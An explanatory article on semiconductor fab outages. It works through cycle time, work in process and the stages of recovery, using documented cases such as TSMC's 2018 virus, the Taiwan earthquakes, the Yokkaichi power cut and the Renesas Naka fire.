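# What semiconductor fab outages reveal about the fragility of chip production

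## How is a chip made, and what does it mean for a factory to recover?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. One wafer holds dozens of large AI processors, or many thousands of the small chips for cars and chargers. Fabs run day and night and seldom stop. When a power cut, earthquake, fire or contaminated chemical stops a fab, its owner may announce within days that production has resumed, while customers remain short of chips for months. The shortage can last that long because each wafer takes months to process, and an outage can destroy some of the unfinished wafers.

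Recovery times matter for AI because so few plants can make the processors that AI models run on. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the think tank CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Some strategists also ask whether a state could gain time by disrupting a rival's AI project, and the answer depends in part on how long chip production takes to recover.

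### From blank wafer to finished chip

A wafer is a polished slice of a bar of very pure silicon. A machine covers it with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, a step that ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* calls deposition. (ASML is the Dutch company that builds the most advanced machines for printing patterns on chips.) A second machine adds a coat of photoresist, which reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the resist with ultraviolet light, and etching removes the material that the resist no longer covers. At some layers the fab also adds impurities to the silicon to change how it conducts, which *How are microchips made?*, by the Belgian research institute imec, calls doping. The fab then strips off the remaining resist, cleans and measures the wafer, and repeats the process for the next layer. The early layers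 form the transistors, and the later ones form the metal wiring between them.

A modern chip can have up to 100 such layers, and each has to line up with the others to within nanometers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Sources differ on how many steps this takes. ASML says hundreds. The television station ABC15, in *Inside TSMC*, reports up to 4,000 at TSMC's plant in Arizona, and a BBC account of the same plant, quoted in 9to5Mac's *A rare look inside the TSMC Arizona plant making chips for Apple*, gives 3,000 to 4,000 operations for each wafer of 4-nanometer chips. (Names such as "4 nanometer" label generations of manufacturing technology; smaller numbers are newer.) The counts probably differ partly because the sources define a step differently and partly because newer processes need extra layers. One of the Arizona engineers told ABC15 that a serious mistake at any point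 makes the wafer useless, and the work has to start over.

Wafers move through a fab in lots of 25, and each lot returns to the same machine many times because machines are too expensive for a fab to buy a separate one for every layer. On the same day, one machine may therefore work on wafers that started production a week ago and others that started three months ago. In Arizona, about 700 sealed pods carry wafers between machines on overhead tracks, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026).

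Cycle time is the time a wafer takes to pass through every processing step in the fab. The engineering website EmbeddedRelated quotes a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra fast cycle time at 2nm* gives a typical figure of 120 days for the 2-nanometer generation, which TSMC is now bringing into volume production. Engineers often estimate cycle time by allowing one to two days per patterned layer, so a process with 80 layers would take 80 to 160 days.

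Most of that time the wafer is waiting. Queues form in front of the busiest machines because machines break down or need maintenance, lots arrive in bunches, and some machines handle one wafer at a time while others wait for a full batch. *FabTime Wafer Fab Cycle Time Tutorial and Queueing Formula Examples* (Chance and Robinson, 2000) accounts for this waiting by defining a fab's capacity as the output it can sustain while the average cycle time stays within some multiple of the pure processing time. At a multiple of three, the tutorial's example, an average wafer spends two thirds of its stay in queues or in transit.

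After a wafer leaves the fab, the manufacturer tests each chip on it, saws the wafer apart and puts the good chips (called dies at this stage) into packages. An AI processor needs advanced packaging, which joins it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The research group Epoch AI, in the *Methodology* behind its data on AI chip components, allows one to four weeks for testing and sawing and about eight more for packaging, final assembly and further tests. It assumes that an AI chip reaches its buyer roughly 10 weeks after its wafer leaves the fab, within a range of 8 to 14. These numbers are rough, since another Epoch AI page places the fabrication of the processor dies about 16 weeks before shipment. Adding the 10-week figure to the 14 to 20 weeks a wafer spends in the fab gives about half a year from starting the wafer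 to delivering its AI chips.

### Why fabs run without pause

Chipmakers keep their machines as busy as they can, largely because the equipment is so expensive. TSMC planned to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on new plant and equipment in 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A machine loses value at the same rate whether it is running or idle, and processing one more wafer costs little by comparison.

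The physical process is also vulnerable to interruption. Dust is the best-known hazard, since one speck can ruin a chip. According to ASML, most chipmakers keep their cleanrooms to a standard that allows at most 10 particles between 100 and 200 nanometers across in each cubic meter of air, and none larger. A clean modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume. Fans maintain the cleanroom standard by continuously recirculating the air through filters. If they stop, staff have to clean and measure the room again before it is safe for wafers.

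A fab needs a steady supply of electricity because a furnace must hold its temperature, and a vacuum chamber its pressure, throughout a step. If the power fails partway through, the wafers inside may come out with a film of the wrong thickness or a pattern cut to the wrong depth. Wafers waiting between steps are in less danger, but a delay can still harm them. Some steps must follow each other within hours because a freshly cleaned surface begins to react with the air.

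Machines may also need to be recalibrated. After an earthquake, or after cooling down during a power cut, a lithography machine may switch on normally but print its patterns a few nanometers out of place, which is enough to spoil the chips. Engineers therefore run test wafers through it, measure the results and adjust the machine until its chips meet specification again. This process is called requalification, and a fab may have to do it for hundreds of machines.

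### Counting what an outage costs

All the partly finished wafers inside a fab at a given moment make up its work in process. Its size follows from a theorem about queues, which Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, set out for managers. In any system that has settled into a steady state, the average number of items inside equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. For a fab:

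work in process = wafer starts per month × cycle time in months

Wafer starts are the new wafers a fab begins processing. In an example from Little and Graves, a fab starts 1,000 wafers a day and holds 45,000 on average, so a wafer spends an average of 45 days in the fab. This calculation doesn't depend on the order in which the wafers move or the number of machines.

In steady running, a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and has a cycle time of three months holds 300,000 wafers and finishes 100,000 a month, or about 3,300 a day. This is a very large fab, about the size at which TSMC begins to use the name "Gigafab", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives an ultra rare video look inside its fabs*.

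If this fab stops for two days and every wafer survives, it loses two days of output, about 6,700 wafers. If an equally short stop also ruins a fifth of the work in process, the fab has to scrap another 60,000 wafers, or 18 days of output. The loss from scrap alone is nine times the loss from the stoppage, even though the machines might restart on the same morning in both cases.

The two losses also arrive at different times. With the clean two-day stop, no finished wafers come out for two days, and then output returns to normal, two days behind schedule. The effect of scrap depends on where the ruined wafers were. If they were spread evenly along the route, the fab's output runs a fifth below normal for three months. If they were all in the first fifth of the route, output stays normal for more than two months, because the wafers further along are unharmed, and then stops for 18 days.

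Little's law describes averages in a fab that is running steadily, so it can be used to estimate the wafers at risk just before an outage but not to predict the recovery. It also gives a slightly high count if the cycle time used ignores wafers that fail and leave early. INFICON, which publishes software for managing fabs, gives an example with 5,000 starts a week and a four-week cycle. Multiplying the two gives 20,000 wafers in process, but if early failures bring the average stay of all wafers down to 3.5 weeks, the fab holds 17,500. For the same reason, the 300,000 above is slightly high for a real plant.

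### Four dates of recovery

"Production has resumed" can refer to several days. Suppose the example fab stops on 1 March and scraps part of its work in process. The first machines restart on 3 March, and requalifying the rest takes another two weeks. The fab makes AI processors, which take about 10 weeks to go from finished wafer to sale.

| Date | What has happened by then | In the example |
|---|---|---|
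| Restart | Some machines process wafers again | 3 March |
| Capacity recovery | The fab can process as many wafers as before the outage | 17 March |
| Output recovery | Finished wafers leave the fab at the earlier rate | by 17 June |
| Shipment recovery | Customers receive chips at the earlier rate | by 26 August |

The long interval in the middle is the cycle time. A wafer started on 17 March, the first day of full capacity, comes out on 17 June. Until then, the gaps left by scrapped wafers are still moving through the line. Shipments lag further because the chips must then be tested and packaged. With no scrap or damage, the first three dates would fall almost together, because each wafer would continue from where it stopped. Customers would see only a two-day dip about 10 weeks later.

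An owner who reports the restart and a customer who complains in July are both telling the truth. A factory can also pass all four dates without ever replacing the lost wafers. Shipment recovery means that monthly deliveries are back at their old level, but the shortfall from the months in between remains unless someone makes extra chips.

### Stocks, spare capacity and rushed wafers

Whether customers notice an outage depends first on the chipmaker's stocks. A chipmaker with 18 days' worth of tested dies can package and ship them during the gap in its output, so its customers need not run short. Many firms keep such a reserve, known as a die bank, because unpackaged dies are cheap to store and quick to finish. EmbeddedRelated cites Pericom Semiconductor, which could turn them into finished products in three weeks or less.

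Published inventory figures make these reserves look larger than they are. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, several big makers of automotive and industrial chips never reported less than 75 days of inventory, even as their customers were closing assembly lines. EmbeddedRelated explains that accountants count wafers still inside the fab as inventory, and at Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, these made up most of the total. Such work in process offers little protection against an outage, which may destroy it. TSMC's inventory rose to 87 days in the second quarter of 2026, but the company attributed the increase mainly to the ramp-up of 2-nanometer production, so the extra days hardly represent a reserve of spare chips. The figures are clearer for Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors. It held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, in January 2026, and Epoch AI lists $8.8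 billion of that as finished goods, an equal amount as work in process and the rest as raw materials. That covers all of Nvidia's products, and some finished chips may suit only certain buyers. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 of the company's older H200 processors were in stock at the end of 2025, probably for sale to China once export approval came.

Buyers can hold stocks too, but they had almost none during the shortage. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that buyers' median inventory of the hardest-to-get chips fell from 40 days in 2019 to fewer than five in 2021. The department pointed out that a factory with three to five days of chips may have to shut when a fab overseas closes for two or three weeks.

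Stocks only cover the gap, and a fab needs spare capacity to replace the lost wafers. Some of that capacity comes from work it no longer has to do. If the 60,000 ruined wafers were half finished on average, the fab is spared the other half of the work on them. Because the same machines process early and late layers, it could at best use the freed time to make about 30,000 extra wafers, cutting the final loss to nine days of output. To make up the remaining 30,000, it must run above its usual rate. If it can start 5 percent more wafers, or 5,000 a month, it needs six months to start them all and three more to finish the last ones. A fab that was already full may never make them up.

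Starting more wafers when a fab is already busy tends to backfire, because queues lengthen steeply as its machines approach full use. McKinsey's *The power of digital* describes a fab whose managers responded to changes in demand by starting extra wafers. The line clogged, cycle times rose, and machine use fell. The remedy was to start fewer wafers, which McKinsey calls counterintuitive.

So it matters a good deal how full fabs are before an outage. The usual measure is capacity utilization, which Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* defines as the percentage of available manufacturing capacity in use at a given time. Across the industry it stayed above 90 percent from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, according to the Department of Commerce, which called that level incredibly high for a process that needs regular maintenance. CNAS reports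 that utilization of TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make the newest AI processors, has been near or even above 100 percent since late 2025, up from around 70 percent early that year. TSMC reached that level partly by delaying maintenance. It has also been converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work and sharing capacity between generations. One would expect a company to take these measures after an outage, but TSMC is already taking them to meet ordinary demand. Building more capacity takes 18 to 24 months on average according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), and two to four years or longer according to CNAS. Both estimates are too long for new capacity to help with any but the very worst outages.

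Fabs can also rush a batch of wafers, called a "hot lot," by moving it to the front of every queue. This saves a lot of time because queues account for most of the cycle time. Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer that plans mass production in 2027, promises to finish 2-nanometer hot lots in 15 days, according to Bits&Chips, but it has yet to show this at volume. In a full fab, a hot lot also makes every other wafer wait longer, so rushing mostly changes which customer gets chips first. Moving later orders forward similarly takes production from a later period. After a contaminated chemical ruined wafers in 2019, TSMC softened the impact on its first quarter by moving up production planned for the second, according to Williams in *TSMC $550 Million Blunder Destroyed Thousands Of NVIDIA GPU Wafers*.

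## How fast does output return when the machines survive?

Malware, power cuts and earthquakes usually leave a fab's buildings and nearly all its machines intact. The owner then has to get the machines working within specification again and decide which wafers to keep. In the best-documented cases, this took from three days to more than a month, and the length of the interruption was a poor predictor of how long recovery took.

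### A virus at TSMC

On the evening of 3 August 2018, TSMC's staff made a mistake while installing software on a new machine, and a virus spread to other machines in the company's Taiwanese fabs. TSMC (2018) announced on 5 August that about 80 percent of the affected machines were working again by two that afternoon. The rest were working by 6 August, according to TSMC's annual report.

The virus was a variant of WannaCry, which had infected more than 200,000 users in over 150 countries the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt*. It did not target TSMC specifically. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the incident "purely our negligence." He also said nobody had demanded a ransom, Chen reported in the Taipei Times. The chief financial officer, Lora Ho, said in Bloomberg's *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by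 Computer Virus* (2018) that viruses had reached TSMC before, but this was the first to affect its production lines.

TSMC first expected the virus outage to reduce its third-quarter revenue by about 3 percent. A day later it lowered this estimate to 2 percent, or roughly $170 million. It said it was confident of making up the delayed shipments in the fourth quarter, but it had already made up about 75 percent of them by the end of September, according to its third-quarter results. That left only about half a percent of a quarter's revenue still delayed. Revenue for the quarter was $8.49 billion, within the $8.45 billion to $8.55 billion that TSMC had forecast before the virus. Strong demand for new chips helped, so this doesn't prove that TSMC lost no sales to the virus. TSMC later cut its growth forecast for the year from between 7 and 9 percent to about 6.5 percent, but it blamed weak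 demand for chips that mine cryptocurrency.

The timing suggests that most of the delayed wafers survived. The last machine returned only eight weeks before the end of the quarter, and an average wafer spends about 12 weeks in a fab, so TSMC can't have caught up by starting new wafers. It must have finished wafers that were already partway through, or shipped some from stock. It also had some spare capacity, because Ho told analysts in the *TSM Q3 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) that its 28-nanometer lines were not full that year.

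TSMC still booked a loss of NT$2.596 billion (about $84 million), almost exactly 1 percent of the quarter's revenue. Five months later, it expected to lose more than twice as much from a bad batch of photoresist.

The 7-nanometer fabs, then TSMC's most advanced, took the longest to recover, according to Chen. They also made the chips in greatest demand.

### Ransomware at X-FAB and MKS

Two later incidents were deliberate ransomware attacks, in which attackers use malware to demand payment, usually for unlocking the victim's data. The first hit X-FAB, which makes chips for cars, industry and medical devices on much older processes than TSMC's. On 5 July 2020, X-FAB shut down all its computer systems on the advice of security experts and stopped production at all six of its sites as a precaution (X-FAB, 2020). By 13 July one site was working again, and X-FAB expected the others to follow within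 a week. After a detailed check, it expected no damage to the wafers in process.

X-FAB's stop of about two weeks was several times longer than TSMC's, yet the company lost hardly any output. The pandemic had cut new orders by a third from one quarter to the next, and X-FAB had already planned a two-week closure of its fabs for later that summer to save money, so it moved the closure forward. In October, X-FAB reported that all its sites had been able to fill their orders and catch up on any delays. Third-quarter revenue was also within the company's forecast, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because X-FAB issued that forecast more than seven weeks after the attack.

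The second victim, MKS Instruments, supplies instruments and subsystems for the machines that make chips. It found ransomware in its systems on 3 February 2023. On 27 February, MKS Instruments (2023) still expected to need some weeks to restore its manufacturing and service operations. The restoration was complete by 3 May. Before the attack, the company had expected first-quarter revenue of about $1 billion, but it took in $794 million. MKS Instruments reported that its sales to the semiconductor industry fell 39 percent, from $503 million in the previous quarter to $309 million.

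Applied Materials, which builds machines for fabs, warned that a disruption at a major supplier would cut its sales for the quarter by $250 million. It didn't name the supplier, but BNN Bloomberg linked the shortfall to MKS. A supplier outage like this delays the new machines and parts that a fab needs for expansion or repair, but doesn't by itself stop a working fab.

Both companies expected to recover the lost sales. MKS hoped to recoup the vast majority by the end of June, according to *MKS optimistic on $200M ransomware recovery* (2023). A normal quarter plus the missing $200 million would have come to about $1.2 billion, but in May MKS forecast $980 million, give or take $50 million. Either demand had weakened, as the company said, or MKS didn't expect to clear the whole backlog by the end of June.

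### Two earthquakes in Taiwan

TSMC has restarted after recent earthquakes about as quickly as it did after the virus, even though an earthquake shakes every machine in a fab at once. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024. TSMC (2024) told investors later that month that more than 70 percent of its machines were working within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. The fabs never lost power, and their structures were undamaged. No critical machines broke, including the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

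TSMC still had to scrap some wafers. It expected to recover most of the lost production within the second quarter, according to Insider Monkey's *Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). It estimated the loss at NT$3 billion, or about $92 million, according to Reuters' *TSMC estimates losses of $92.4 million due to Taiwan earthquake* (2024).

TSMC announced in May that its revenue rose 20.9 percent from March to April, the month of the earthquake. The increase doesn't rule out losses to customers, because most of the wafers sold in April must have been finished or nearly finished when the earthquake struck. Any loss of revenue from scrapped wafers would have shown up later, spread over the following months.

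The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost more. It struck much closer to TSMC's fabs in the southern city of Tainan, and several strong aftershocks followed during the Lunar New Year holiday. TSMC (2025) again found no structural damage, but scrapped more wafers and estimated its loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance. It now expected first-quarter revenue near the bottom of its forecast range of $25 billion to $25.8 billion, about 1.6 percent below the midpoint. TSMC kept its full-year outlook and said it was trying to recover the lost production.

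TSMC never published a count of the wafers damaged in January, but TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) relays an estimate from the Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper. The newspaper's unnamed supply-chain sources put the damage at 25,000 to 30,000 wafers at a fab for 3- and 5-nanometer chips and more than 30,000 at an older one. TSMC has not confirmed these numbers. If they were right, and if the whole loss came from wafers, each wafer would have cost TSMC less than $3,000. That seems low for its newest processes, even allowing for the insurance and for wafers that were only partly finished. The sources may have counted too many wafers, or included some that TSMC could still use.

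Press estimates can also be too low. The day after the 2024 earthquake, Taiwanese media put the damage at about $60 million. TSMC said the figure had not come from the company, according to Asia Economy's *TSMC "Over 80% of Facilities Restored"*. TSMC's own estimate two weeks later was about 50% higher.

TSMC's newest fabs were the slowest to recover from the virus but the fastest to recover from the earthquakes. In 2024 they had 80 percent of their machines running again within ten hours, compared with 70 percent across the company, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* (2024). In 2025 the fab for 3- and 5-nanometer chips was reportedly in full operation after two days, while it was still unclear when the older one would be. The newer building has a higher earthquake rating, and TSMC says it applies lessons from each earthquake to its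 new fabs, including better ways to anchor machines and isolate them from the ground.

### Thirteen minutes without power

At Yokkaichi in central Japan, a far smaller interruption took much longer to repair. Toshiba Memory, now Kioxia, and Western Digital jointly operated a campus there that made NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. On 15 June 2019 the region lost power for 13 minutes. Shilov (2019) reported in *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage* that the cut affected all five fabs and the research center.

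Two weeks after the power cut, the fabs were still partly idle, and Toshiba Memory expected full production by mid-July (Yamazaki, 2019, *Toshiba Memory says central Japan chip plant to resume full production*). That date may have been slightly optimistic, because on 31 July, more than six weeks after the cut, Western Digital's chief executive said only that "nearly all" of the equipment was back to normal (Shilov, 2019, *Western Digital*).

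Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about 6 exabytes of flash, enough for six million one-terabyte drives, mostly in the quarter from July to September. Shilov, an outside observer, estimated that this was about half of the company's quarterly supply. Toshiba Memory published no figure, though some observers thought it might have lost as much as 9 exabytes. The campus made about 35 percent of the world's NAND flash by revenue. If both partners lost half a quarter's output, the world lost about a sixth of its supply for that quarter.

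The financial cost also differed greatly from TSMC's losses. Western Digital's *Form 8-K* (2019) reports a loss of $145 million for the quarter that ended in June and an expected $170 million to $190 million more in the next. Dividing each loss by the company's average daily revenue at the time gives a rough comparison.

| Outage | Owner's loss | Revenue per day | Loss in days of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
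| TSMC, virus, 2018 | NT$2.6 billion | NT$2.8 billion | 0.9 |
| TSMC, earthquake, 2024 | NT$3.0 billion | NT$7.9 billion | 0.4 |
| TSMC, earthquake, 2025 | NT$5.3 billion | NT$9.5 billion | 0.6 |
| Western Digital, power cut, 2019 | $315–335 million | $40 million | 8 |

The earthquake losses are net of insurance, so the actual damage was somewhat larger. Western Digital's figure of eight days of revenue also understates the harm to its flash business, because the company's revenue includes hard disks, which Yokkaichi doesn't make.

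Western Digital's customers seem to have noticed much less than these numbers suggest. For the quarter with most of the missing flash, the company forecast revenue of $3.8 billion to $4 billion, up from $3.6 billion the quarter before. The new quarter was a week longer than usual, so forecast revenue per week was flat. The company could withstand the loss because the market had a glut of flash. It held inventory equal to about three months of its cost of sales, including hard disks and unfinished goods, and it had booked $264 million over the year for running factories below capacity. The outage helped end the glut. By the last quarter of 2019, contract prices for flash had recovered because the power cut caused shortages, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Western Digital*.

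### Why minutes can cost weeks

The power cut ruined wafers and put machines out of specification. For each wafer caught inside a machine, engineers have to work out how far the step had got when the power failed. They can rescue some of these wafers. For example, if a lithography machine stopped while printing a pattern, they can strip off the photoresist, apply a new coat and print the pattern again. An interrupted etch is much harder to fix because they can't put back the material the machine has removed. Other wafers may look sound but have a hidden flaw, and the owner may scrap them too rather than risk sending bad chips to a customer.

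The length of the delay at Yokkaichi allows a rough estimate of the scrap. Suppose that the campus lost half a quarter's output and that its cycle time was about three months. By Little's law, it then held roughly a quarter's output at any moment. A complete stop from 15 June to mid-July would have reduced output by a third of a quarter's worth. The campus stopped only in part, so at least another sixth of a quarter's output must have been lost in some other way. Most of that was probably scrap, though machines that ran slowly after mid-July may account for some of it. If all of it was scrap, the power cut ruined at least one in six of the wafers on the campus.

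Bringing the machines back takes longer than restoring the power. Staff must first get the cooling water, gases and exhaust running steadily and check that the air is clean. Furnaces have to warm up slowly because rapid temperature changes can crack their quartz tubes. In chambers that deposit films, some of the material builds up on the inner walls during normal production. When the walls cool, it can flake off and land on the next wafers, so staff may have to open and clean the chamber before using it again. Requalification starts only after these steps.

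Earthquakes cause some of the same problems by shaking equipment. TrendForce reported after the 2024 earthquake that quartz parts had broken at one of TSMC's new fabs and let moisture into equipment, although TSMC said no critical machines were damaged. Industry insiders cited by Wccftech said that lithography machines take longer than others to bring back because the chipmaker needs its suppliers and their special calibration tools. When several fabs need help in the same week, as five did at Yokkaichi, the number of specialists that suppliers have nearby also limits how fast the fabs can recover.

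TSMC's fabs kept their power during the April 2024 earthquake, so their pumps and fans could keep running and their furnaces could stay hot. A machine that has stopped safely under power may need little more than an inspection and a few test wafers. This is probably the main reason TSMC lost only three days to a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, while Yokkaichi lost a month to a 13-minute power cut. The virus was milder still in this respect, since it affected the computers that run the machines and not the electricity supply.

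Announcements about recovered machines can make output look higher than it is. A wafer has to pass through every kind of machine on its route. If 800 of a fab's 1,000 machines are working, it may be able to process 80 percent of its usual wafers. But if the 200 idle machines include every machine for a single step, no wafer can get past that step. The fab can keep finishing wafers that have already passed it, but only until they run out. TSMC's 80 percent recovery figure on 5 August 2018 was compatible with almost any level of output, and the full recovery a day later is much better evidence about output.

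A fab may still need weeks before production runs smoothly, even after all its machines are running again. During a partial restart, wafers pile up in front of the machines that return last, while machines later in the process run out of wafers. When the last machines start, the backlog moves through the later steps, lengthening one queue after another. Deliveries can therefore be uneven even when every machine works.

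### A warning in Texas

Advance warning should save some wafers, because a fab can finish the steps in progress and shut its machines down in an orderly way. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, had warning in February 2021, when a winter storm overwhelmed the state's electricity grid and the authorities ordered chipmakers in the area to halt. NXP and Infineon fabs stopped too. "The power and water outage were preannounced, so we did have time to prepare," a Samsung executive said later, as quoted by SamMobile. He thought the company had returned to normal earlier than expected.

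The Austin fab still took more than a month to return to full capacity, according to DCD, a trade publication. By 31 March it had reached 90 percent of its usual production, and in late April Samsung called it fully normal (Kim, 2021, *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown*). This recovery was at least as slow as the one at Yokkaichi, which had no warning. The comparison is imperfect because Austin went without power or water for far longer than Yokkaichi's 13 minutes, so its machines had time to cool completely. Even after an orderly shutdown, a fab has to restart cold machines and requalify them.

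Samsung said that the outage affected about 71,000 wafers and caused 300 billion to 400 billion won in damage, or roughly $270 million to $360 million. That is $3,800 to $5,100 a wafer. The "affected" wafers may include some that Samsung scrapped and some that it could not start or finish on time.

Samsung's customers had fewer other sources of chips than Western Digital's, because the chip shortage had already filled other fabs and nearly emptied buyers' stocks. Samsung, which also makes phones and screens, said the shortage was affecting its own products. It promised to get as much as it could out of its existing fabs, but the extra capacity it offered customers was a new line at Pyeongtaek in South Korea, which was not due to operate fully until the second half of the year.

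## How long does recovery take after a fire or explosion?

After a fire, a fab's owner usually also has to clear soot out of the cleanroom and replace burned machines. Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the small control chips in cars, had to do both in 2021 and published its progress in more detail than most other owners have. The fire burned a twentieth of one cleanroom. The fab took 97 days to return to full capacity, and deliveries were still below pre-fire levels after more than four months. Intel expected to restart an Israeli fab within three weeks of an explosion in October 2026, while Asahi Kasei Microdevices, another Japanese chipmaker, never reopened a fab that burned in 2020.

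### The fire at Naka

The fire began at 2:47 a.m. on 19 March 2021, in a machine that plates copper wiring onto wafers, on the first floor of the N3 building at Renesas' Naka factory, northeast of Tokyo. It was out by 8:12 a.m. It had burned about 600 square meters, or 5 percent of the floor's 12,000-square-meter cleanroom, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021). Nobody was hurt. The fire damaged the pure-water supply and the air conditioning. Renesas initially found no damage to the building but later reinforced some beams. An older production line and a wafer-testing line elsewhere on the site kept running.

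Renesas first counted 11 burned machines, about 2 percent of those in N3. After inspecting more than 90 percent of the machines on the first floor, it raised the count to 23, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021). The 2 percent figure implies that N3 held roughly 550 machines, so the fire damaged about 4 percent of them. The undamaged machines could not make chips by themselves. The second floor escaped the fire, but products needed processing on both floors, so Renesas could not ship anything by running that floor alone.

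Eleven days after the fire, Renesas estimated that it could still turn about three quarters of the unfinished wafers into finished products.

### From restart to full capacity

Renesas restarted N3 on 17 April, 29 days after the fire. Capacity that day was just under 10 percent of its pre-fire level, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021). By 28 April it was a little under 40 percent, chief executive Hidetoshi Shibata told investors in Renesas' *First Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call* (2021). It was 88 percent at the end of May (Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021)) and reached 100 percent on the evening of 24 June (Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021)).

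These dates allow a rough estimate of the production lost to the fire. A day at 40 percent of capacity, for example, counts as 0.6 of a lost day. If capacity rose evenly between the reported dates, the losses add up as follows.

| Period in 2021 | Length | Average capacity | Full days of output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March to 17 April | 29 days | 0% | 29.0 |
| 17 to 28 April | 11 days | 25% | 8.3 |
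| 28 April to 31 May | 33 days | 64% | 11.9 |
| 31 May to 24 June | 24 days | 94% | 1.4 |
| Total | 97 days | | about 51 |

Capacity probably rose in jumps as machines came back into service. The total would be about 40 days if each jump came right after a reported date, and about 62 if each came just before the next one.

More than half of the loss came before the restart. Renesas lost less than a day and a half of output in the last 24 days, while it was waiting for the final 12 percent of its capacity. The 97-day figure therefore makes the outage look about twice as bad as it was. Restarting one week earlier would have helped customers far more than reaching 100 percent at the end of May, as Renesas had originally planned.

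The ruined wafers added to the lost output. Renesas expected shipments to return to normal about 70 days after the restart, based on a typical product's lead time, which suggests that a wafer spent roughly two months in the fab. By Little's law, N3 then held about two months' worth of output, so the quarter of its wafers that were ruined was worth about 15 days. N3 could use some of the freed machine time for other wafers, so the extra loss was probably between one and two weeks.

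The company's accounts point to a similar total. N3's output was worth about ¥13 billion ($120 million) a month. From April to June, the fire reduced shipments by ¥18.7 billion before any offsetting measures, according to Renesas' *2Q 2021 Presentation* (2021). That equals about 44 days of N3's output, excluding later losses, as shipments had not recovered by the end of June.

Western Digital lost about as much output to the power cut at Yokkaichi, around 45 days' worth if the outage wiped out half a quarter's supply of its flash, as Shilov estimated. Yokkaichi probably scrapped many more days' worth of wafers than Naka, which kept most of its own, but Yokkaichi still had all its machines and regained its capacity much sooner.

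### Cleaning the room and replacing the machines

Workers restored the cleanroom first. They reinforced the beams by 29 March, then cleaned the floor, the space beneath it, the walls and the area above the ceiling, and replaced the air filters. As many as 1,600 people a day came to help from partner companies, equipment makers, materials suppliers and construction firms, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). The cleanroom was running again at 9 p.m. on 9 April, three weeks after the fire and slightly ahead of the mid-April target. Production restarted eight days later.

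Help on this scale makes Naka a poor guide to how fast an ordinary fab would recover from the same fire. Carmakers were already short of chips, so Renesas' customers and suppliers had strong reasons to help. A fab whose products mattered less might have waited longer for workers and machines.

Renesas had trouble getting replacement machines at first. On 30 March it expected to get only 11 of the 23 in April and warned that some might not arrive until after June. By 19 April it had secured 17 for April and one for May, and was negotiating a delivery date for another. It decided that it could do without the other four for the time being and still reach full capacity, because the new machines were faster than the old ones and other factories could take over some of the work.

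Much of the capacity missing at the restart must have been in steps other than copper plating. The fire had damaged three of N3's seven copper-plating machines, but Renesas didn't expect the same fault in the other four, which were of a different design. With four of seven machines left, plating capacity would have been well above 10 percent. The other steps must have been short of capacity either because replacement machines hadn't arrived or because Renesas hadn't yet requalified machines that had survived. The published updates don't show how much each cause contributed.

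Installing and testing a new machine can take about a month, even when a supplier has one ready to ship. The last machine delivered was a chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) machine, which polishes a wafer flat before the next layer goes on. It arrived on 27 May, and Renesas expected to have it running by the middle of June. N3 reached full capacity on 24 June, four weeks after the delivery.

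Renesas also had a minor setback on 21 April, when smoke came from an electrical panel for the vehicles that carry wafers around the building. Staff put it out immediately, and production resumed three and a half hours later, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 7* (2021). The company did not change its forecast.

### Making the chips elsewhere

About two thirds of N3's products could in principle come from Renesas' other fabs or from foundries, which make chips for other companies. The remaining third had no alternative source. Two days after the fire, Renesas warned that it could not move all of the transferable production at once, because the chip shortage had already filled most factories.

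Renesas's outlook improved over the following month. On 30 March, it expected that if it had to replace two months of N3's output, it could replace a little over 90 percent of the production that it could outsource and 73 percent of what its own fabs could take on. Three weeks later it raised the figure for outsourced production to 98 percent, because the substitute production would start earlier and in larger amounts than planned.

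These percentages exclude the products that only N3 could make, and they don't show when the substitute chips would reach customers. A wafer started at another fab in April still had to go through every step there. From April to June, Renesas offset ¥6 billion of the ¥18.7 billion in missing shipments, or about a third. Substitute production contributed less than that, because the ¥6 billion also included chips from stock and products Renesas could finish after obtaining scarce materials.

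Substitute production mattered more later in the year. An analyst on the July earnings call recalled that Renesas had expected to recover about 90 percent of the loss within 2021 through substitute production and other measures. Shibata had no updated percentage, but he thought the trend would match or slightly exceed that forecast, according to Renesas' *Second Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call* (2021). If he was right, the fire only delayed most of the missing sales.

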